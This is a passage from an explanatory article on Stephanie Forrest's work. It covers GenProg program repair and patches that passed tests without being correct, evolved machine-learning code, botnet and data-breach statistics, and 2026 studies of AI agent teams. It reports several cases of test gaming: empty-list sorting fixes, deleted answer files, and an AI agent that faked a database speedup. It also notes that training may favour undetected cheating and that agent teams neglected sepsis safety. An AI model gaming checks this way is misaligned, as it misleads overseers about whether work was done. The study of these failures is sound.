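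The repaired loop subtracts the last 366 days, reaches zero and stops with the right year, which is all the function in the example prints. But `days` now ends at 0 on that date instead of 366, so a program that then calculated the month and day from it would get them wrong. None of the seven tests would reveal the error.

In 2011 Forrest told Garcia, in *Evolving software inspired by natural selection*, that human programmers would take longer than GenProg because they would "at least have to read the code". By then, GenProg had repaired 16 programs, taking less than six minutes each on average.

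In the much larger 2012 study, Le Goues and colleagues collected 105 bugs from the histories of eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. They reported that GenProg repaired 55. The experiment cost $403 in rented computing time, or $7.32 per repair, including failed attempts. They counted a patch as a repair if it passed all the tests, and they had not inspected every patch by hand.

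### Patches that passed without being correct

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind this result. They found that 304 produced a wrong output on at least one of GenProg's test inputs. GenProg had accepted them because many of the tests did not check the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error.

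The test script for the web language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test system ran the script on the patched copy of PHP. A bad patch could therefore pass by making the script crash or making it exit as if every test had succeeded.

The remaining 110 patches produced the right outputs on the test inputs, but only five were correct, and those five repaired two of the 105 bugs. On that count, a correct repair cost about $200 instead of $7.32, not including the cost of paying a programmer to identify the correct patches. Of the 110 patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. One bug in libtiff was a faulty check for numbers too large to store. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

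These deletions also affect how to interpret the robustness experiments. Deleting a feature looks like a neutral mutation if no test uses the feature properly, and can look like a repair if the only test that uses it is the one that fails.

Better tests did not help GenProg find more correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran it again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and when they added tests for those too, it produced none. They also built Kali, a much simpler system that only removes functionality and does not use evolution. Kali correctly repaired three of the 105 bugs, compared with two for GenProg, and found patches that passed the tests for 27, compared with 18.

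This result casts doubt on how much evolution contributed. Selection works by building on partial successes, as in the Zune example, where one variant passed one of the two failing tests before the other. Most of the 105 bugs had only one failing test, which a variant either passed or failed, so the search had little to guide it and could become nearly random.

Forrest's group later improved its measurements. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues (2015), in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, expanded the collection to 185 bugs and validated them all more rigorously. They also added 998 bugs from students' programs, with two independent test suites for each assignment, so that researchers can use one suite to find a repair and the other to judge it. In 2019, after the first GenProg paper had won an award for its influence, Forrest and her colleagues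 gave a talk on the lessons of a decade of this work. In its title, *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*, they acknowledge the central difficulty. In the abstract, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) say that some of the GenProg paper's ideas had lasted and others were "not as prescient".

Forrest told Campbell in 2024 that industry had adopted her group's methods of finding repairs and that this work had created a new subfield of software engineering. The group did influence the field, but later tools have superseded GenProg itself. One of its successors, Prophet, learned the features of successful human patches and used them to rank its own candidate patches. According to Qi and colleagues, Prophet correctly repaired 14 of the same 105 bugs.

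AI coding agents have taken learning from human code much further. In 2026 an agent typically reads the bug report and the relevant code, which GenProg did not do, then reproduces the failure, writes a change and runs the tests, revising the change if they fail. Unlike GenProg, it can write statements that appear nowhere in the program. It can also often infer what the programmer intended, whereas GenProg relied only on the tests.

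### When the test leaves something out

GenProg's bad patches illustrate a general problem with automated search. A search for the highest score will accept any way of getting it, including ways the test writers would have ruled out if they had thought of them. Lehman, Clune and many co-authors, including Forrest, collected cases of this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020).

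Three of their cases come from program repair. In one, researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to that variant and all its competitors. In the third, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

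The empty list and the deleted files need different fixes. The sorting test did not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, and adding that requirement closes the loophole. The program could delete the answers because it had access to the system that tested it, as did the patched copies of PHP. More requirements would not have prevented that, but keeping the answers where the program could not alter them would have.

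Current AI agents can fail in similar ways, though Forrest did not make this comparison. In the example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent sped up a database without storing anything. Its solution passed every test but defeated the database's purpose of keeping data.

GenProg had no information that an empty list was useless, but a current model can usually infer this. Its developers can therefore train it to act on what people evidently want, an option GenProg's designers lacked. But they also need tests to judge whether this training has worked. If those tests miss some kinds of cheating, training may favour those kinds, and the model will seem to cheat less than it does.

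### Evolving machine-learning code

Forrest has also applied evolution directly to machine learning. With Jhe-Yu Liou and Carole-Jean Wu, she built a system that mutates the code of neural networks to make them faster or more accurate. Its forerunner, *GEVO* (2020), evolved code for graphics processors, the chips that run most machine learning. It particularly targeted machine-learning programs because they are "by nature error-tolerant". An image classifier is useful even though it gets some images wrong, so a change that slightly alters its answers may be acceptable.

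*GEVO-ML* (Liou, Forrest and Wu, 2023) extended this from single operations to whole networks. The system copies or deletes operations in a network's code. A copied operation often receives a block of numbers of the wrong size, so the system trims the block or pads it with ones. A variant must run successfully but need not reproduce the original's answers. The search aims to reduce both running time and error, and keeps variants that offer different compromises between the two.

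On one image-classification task, GEVO-ML improved a network's running performance by 90.43% while accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.3%. When it evolved the training process of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 91% to 96% with no loss of speed. Some of the mutations had effects similar to changes human developers make, such as adjusting the learning rate (how far each training step changes the network) or removing unneeded parts.

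This is a better use of evolution than GenProg's in one respect. Accuracy and running time vary by degrees, so selection can reward small improvements, whereas a program either passes or fails a single test. It also applies Forrest's principle of tolerating imperfection, because the user can decide how much accuracy to give up for speed.

But overall accuracy also doesn't show how errors are distributed. In the first task, the error rate rose from 8.8% to 10.7%, an increase of about a fifth. The extra errors could be spread evenly over all kinds of image or concentrated in one. If the images were of people, a search could gain speed by making the network less accurate for a small group. Users of the search would have to measure errors for each group separately to find out.

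Forrest raised a related concern in her 2024 interview with Campbell, though not about GEVO-ML. She listed today's "technological plagues" as including machine-learning systems biased against protected groups, large data systems full of errors, and social media platforms that profit from extremist speech. She said that many of these problems arose because the people who develop and sell technology were isolated from those who use it or are affected by it. No published position of hers on AI alignment turned up.

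## Data and models of how attackers and defenders adapt across networks

Forrest thinks securing the Internet requires policy as well as useful design principles from biology. In her 2015 slides, under the heading "Beyond Biology", she attributes the need for policy to economic, political and psychological realities. Spammers give up when spam is no longer profitable, whatever defences are in place. Attackers and defenders are also in an arms race, so each new defence gives attackers a reason to change their methods.

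She therefore wants researchers to model interventions before anyone tries them, and to ask which would work best, where to deploy them and what harm they might do. Her doctoral student Edwards (2016) argues in *Evidence-based Cybersecurity* that such modelling is needed because most interventions come from experience with particular attacks, and nobody evaluates them systematically on a large scale. Where data are lacking, he uses abstract models. One of them, a game about blame for cyberattacks, suggests that making adversaries better at identifying attackers can sometimes reduce the risk of escalation. Ghanea-Hercock (2012), in *Why Cybersecurity is Hard*, also treats cybersecurity as a complex adaptive system, and warns that policy can influence how such a system evolves but cannot solve it.

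### Spam and the botnets that send it

Most spam comes from botnets, groups of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (2015), Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, including Forrest, studied ten years of spam, from 2005 to 2014. Their data came from a spam trap, an Internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used, so any message sent there was spam. The trap received 127 billion messages from 440 million Internet addresses. They traced senders to 260 Internet providers in 60 countries.

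They divided the number of addresses sending spam from each provider by its number of customers. This infection rate, *W*, usually changed little from week to week but sometimes jumped enormously. One provider in Pakistan had an 800-fold increase in a single week. Their model predicts each week's rate from six factors:

ln *W*(*t*) = *β*₀ ln *W*(*t* − 1) + *β*₁ ln *R* + *β*₂ ln *G* + *β*₃ ln *E* + *β*₄ *P* + *β*₅ ln *D* + error

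- *W*(*t* − 1) is the provider's own infection rate in the previous week.
- *R* is the amount of malicious traffic reaching each customer in the previous week. The group had no traffic records, so they assumed that providers exchange more traffic when they have more customers and are closer together in the network.
- *G* is the previous week's average infection rate among other providers in the region.
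- *E* is the country's economic output per person.
- *P* is the provider's average distance from other networks, counted in steps. Providers at the edge of the Internet tended to have more infections, perhaps because they are small and have few resources to fight them.
- *D* measures how many connections the provider has to other networks.

The previous week's rate matters most by far. The full model accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, compared with 58% without that factor. The other effects are small each week but accumulate. In the last period of the study, doubling a country's output per person is associated with a 2.5% lower infection rate the following week. Because *β*₀ is 0.976, most of that difference carries over to the next week and adds to the new one. If nothing else changed, the rate would eventually settle about 65% lower.

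Providers in heavily infected regions tend to have high rates themselves, but the relationship reverses once the model includes the other factors. The group suggests that spammers first try a whole region and then concentrate on its most vulnerable providers.

The group then used the model to estimate the effects of 12 botnet takedowns, in which police or companies seized a botnet's control servers, cut its communications or arrested its operators. Six takedowns reduced infection rates worldwide in the first week, but only three did so over six weeks. After the McColo takedown in November 2008, the rate fell by 17.4% at first but was 44.6% higher over six weeks. These estimates are uncertain because each takedown happened only once, so the model cannot separate its effect from that of any unrelated spam campaign that began in the same weeks.

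Even after takedowns that worked globally, infections sometimes rose in particular countries. In her slides, Forrest proposes that takedowns push botnets to migrate to less well protected places. The published study presents migration only as a possibility, and found no single factor consistently associated with a rise after a takedown. If botnets reliably moved to the weakest providers, one would expect factors such as national income or position in the network to predict where infections rose. Operators might instead rebuild their botnets in the same places.

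Spam declined over the period, and Edwards and colleagues think other measures were probably the main cause. One decline began in December 2010, as email filters improved. Another began in June 2012, after Visa tightened its rules for merchants and made it harder for spammers to collect payments. The timing fits Forrest's view that incentives matter as much as technical defences, but it doesn't prove that either measure caused a decline.

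### Protecting Peru or Brazil

Forrest's slides also describe a simulated intervention. Her group chose Chile, where a takedown had worked, and asked what the same takedown would have done if another country had been as well protected as Chile.

| Country raised to Chile's level | Fall in that country | Fall in South America | Fall worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 49% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Brazil | 75% | 43% | 4.4% |

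Brazil's larger effect abroad comes mostly from its size. If the benefits stayed inside each country, Brazil would have about 57% of South America's infections (43 ÷ 75) and Peru about 9% (4.5 ÷ 49). On the same assumption, South America would have about a tenth of the world's infections (4.4 ÷ 43), so protecting Peru should reduce the world total by nearly 0.5%. Forrest gives 0.0% and does not explain the difference. Infections may have risen elsewhere in the simulation, as her migration hypothesis predicts, or she may have calculated the world figure differently.

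A simulation fitted to past data is useful for comparing options under the same assumptions. This one gives a reason to start with Brazil if the aim is to reduce spam worldwide, though Peru would still gain a great deal from protecting itself. But the model contains only correlations, and better protection in Brazil would change the incentives that helped produce them, so attackers might respond in ways not seen in the past data. The simulation also does not cover how Brazil could reach Chile's level or what that would cost.

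### Whether data breaches are getting worse

While spam was declining, security companies were reporting alarming growth in data breaches. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest tested this claim in *Hype and heavy tails* (2016, first presented in 2015). They used the 2,253 US breaches between 2005 and September 2015 for which the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that kept a list of publicly reported breaches, gave the number of records exposed. Some were malicious, such as hacking, and others were negligent, such as the loss of a laptop.

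The sizes of malicious breaches follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The distribution has a "heavy tail" of rare but enormous breaches. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, but the mean of the fitted distribution is about 680,000. A single huge breach can therefore make one year's total look like the start of a trend.

To look for a real trend, the group fitted models in which the typical size and daily number of breaches could change over time, with a penalty for added complexity. The best models had no trend in size or frequency for either malicious or negligent breaches, and the result was the same for breaches of at least 500,000 records. The group also simulated many years of breaches with no trend. In 17.6% of cases, the total number of exposed records rose by 282% from one year to the next. Symantec, a security company,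 had reported an increase for 2013 that also comes to 282% after a later correction to one large breach.

This is a strong argument against reading much into annual totals, but weaker evidence that breaches had stayed the same. Breach sizes vary so much that even a large trend is hard to detect. A rough calculation from the group's figures suggests that the median malicious breach would have had to almost triple over the decade for their method to have a better than even chance of finding a trend.

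Forrest's slides list three possible explanations for the flat record. The first is that the situation is not so bad, and the second is that the data are unrepresentative or the analysis is flawed. The third is the Red Queen effect, in which attackers and defenders improved at the same rate. The name comes from a biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their rivals. The article adds that a recent change might not yet show in the data.

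The Red Queen explanation fits Forrest's view of computing best, but the breach record would look equally flat if neither attackers nor defenders had improved. Edwards and colleagues suggest examining whether recent breaches required more sophisticated attacks, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

Later disclosures suggest that the model underestimated the chance of very large breaches. It gave a 16.2% chance of at least one malicious breach of 130 million records or more in the three years to September 2018. If such breaches occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of two or more is just over 1%. In that period, Yahoo disclosed the theft of data from at least 500 million accounts, and Equifax disclosed a breach affecting about 147 million people. These two cases were chosen for their size, so they cannot show that breaches in general got worse. Testing that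 would require repeating the analysis on a full list of breaches since 2015.

Forrest told Berkeley Lab that tackling cybersecurity requires "careful analysis of complex datasets from diverse sources". Her group's two studies fall short of that standard because one relied on a single spam trap and the other on a single list.

### Defending each computer or the whole network

Stacey and Bar-Yam (2013), in *Principles of Security*, argue that defending computers one at a time cannot work. The routers that carry Internet traffic pass on any valid message without checking its contents. Stacey and Bar-Yam compare this to a city without police, where every household has to defend itself. Attackers can take over the weakest computers and use them against the rest, and nobody can stop an attack before it reaches its target.

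They propose having routers block harmful traffic, or using security software that spreads itself from computer to computer like a virus. Either would let the network respond as a whole.

Like Forrest, Stacey and Bar-Yam do not want a central commander, though their position seems to conflict with her preference for autonomous parts. They cite her group's work and take the same lesson from the immune system, in which billions of cells coordinate through local signals. Both sides want detection to be distributed and adaptive, but they differ over what should follow it. In the body, a detection in one place can strengthen the response everywhere, whereas LISYS, Forrest's network intrusion detector, sent its alarms to a human operator. Stacey and Bar-Yam are right that autonomous detectors achieve little if they cannot pass on what they find or act on it.

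Stacey and Bar-Yam's remedies have serious drawbacks, however. A false positive in a router could cut off thousands of people, whereas one on a single computer inconveniences its owner. Self-spreading security software would put the same code on every machine, recreating the monoculture problem, and they admit that it would give malware new opportunities. There is also a political risk. Forrest's slides list blocking and filtering by governments among the threats to the Internet, though she was not replying to Stacey and Bar-Yam. Email filters and payment rules, which coincided with the decline in spam, suggest a middle course because they act on services that many spammers share, without having routers screen every message.

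### Whether decentralization makes groups of AI agents robust

Groups of AI agents face a similar coordination problem. Two 2026 studies compared such groups with single agents, though neither was designed to test Forrest's claims.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents (a manager and eight coders). In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and even treating only 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between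 safety and cost.

Teams chose safety less often than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams, while with the less capable Sonnet 4.6 it was about one point lower. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, so greater capability did not consistently make teams better or worse.

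Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, but the difference fell to about four points when the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

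Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, it also did not reliably help to tell every coder that it was responsible for safety, or to have coders refer all concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a named safety lead, a coder with the authority to change any part of the program. This suggests that a decentralized team needs at least one member who looks at all of the team's work and can act on what it finds. The study used only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

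*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents working for different people who shared a limited resource. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The study compared teams of agents, one for each user, to a single coordinator that served everyone.

Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

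Which remedy worked depended on the setting. A team lead helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group orders, where agents often placed the order before reading a message they had already received. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate agents therefore don't always do worse than a coordinator, but they may need rules that a coordinator does not. Besides having central control, the coordinator saw every user's request directly, which gave it another advantage.

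Neither study tested robustness in Forrest's sense, since the researchers did not disable agents or introduce an attacker. A coordinator that performs best under normal conditions is also a single point of failure. The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* lacked diversity, another of her principles, because every agent in a team ran on the same model.

Two other experiments suggest that this matters. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents given a shared warning kept avoiding a road that would have saved them time. The researchers attribute this to the agents' similar decision rules. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups of nine agents. To finish all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to one resource and at least two to another,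 so it failed if every agent made the same choice. In one comparison, the researchers gave the agents in each group different random numbers instead of the same one. Total requests to the first resource hardly changed (158 compared with 160), but the choices within groups became mixed enough for nine groups to finish every job.
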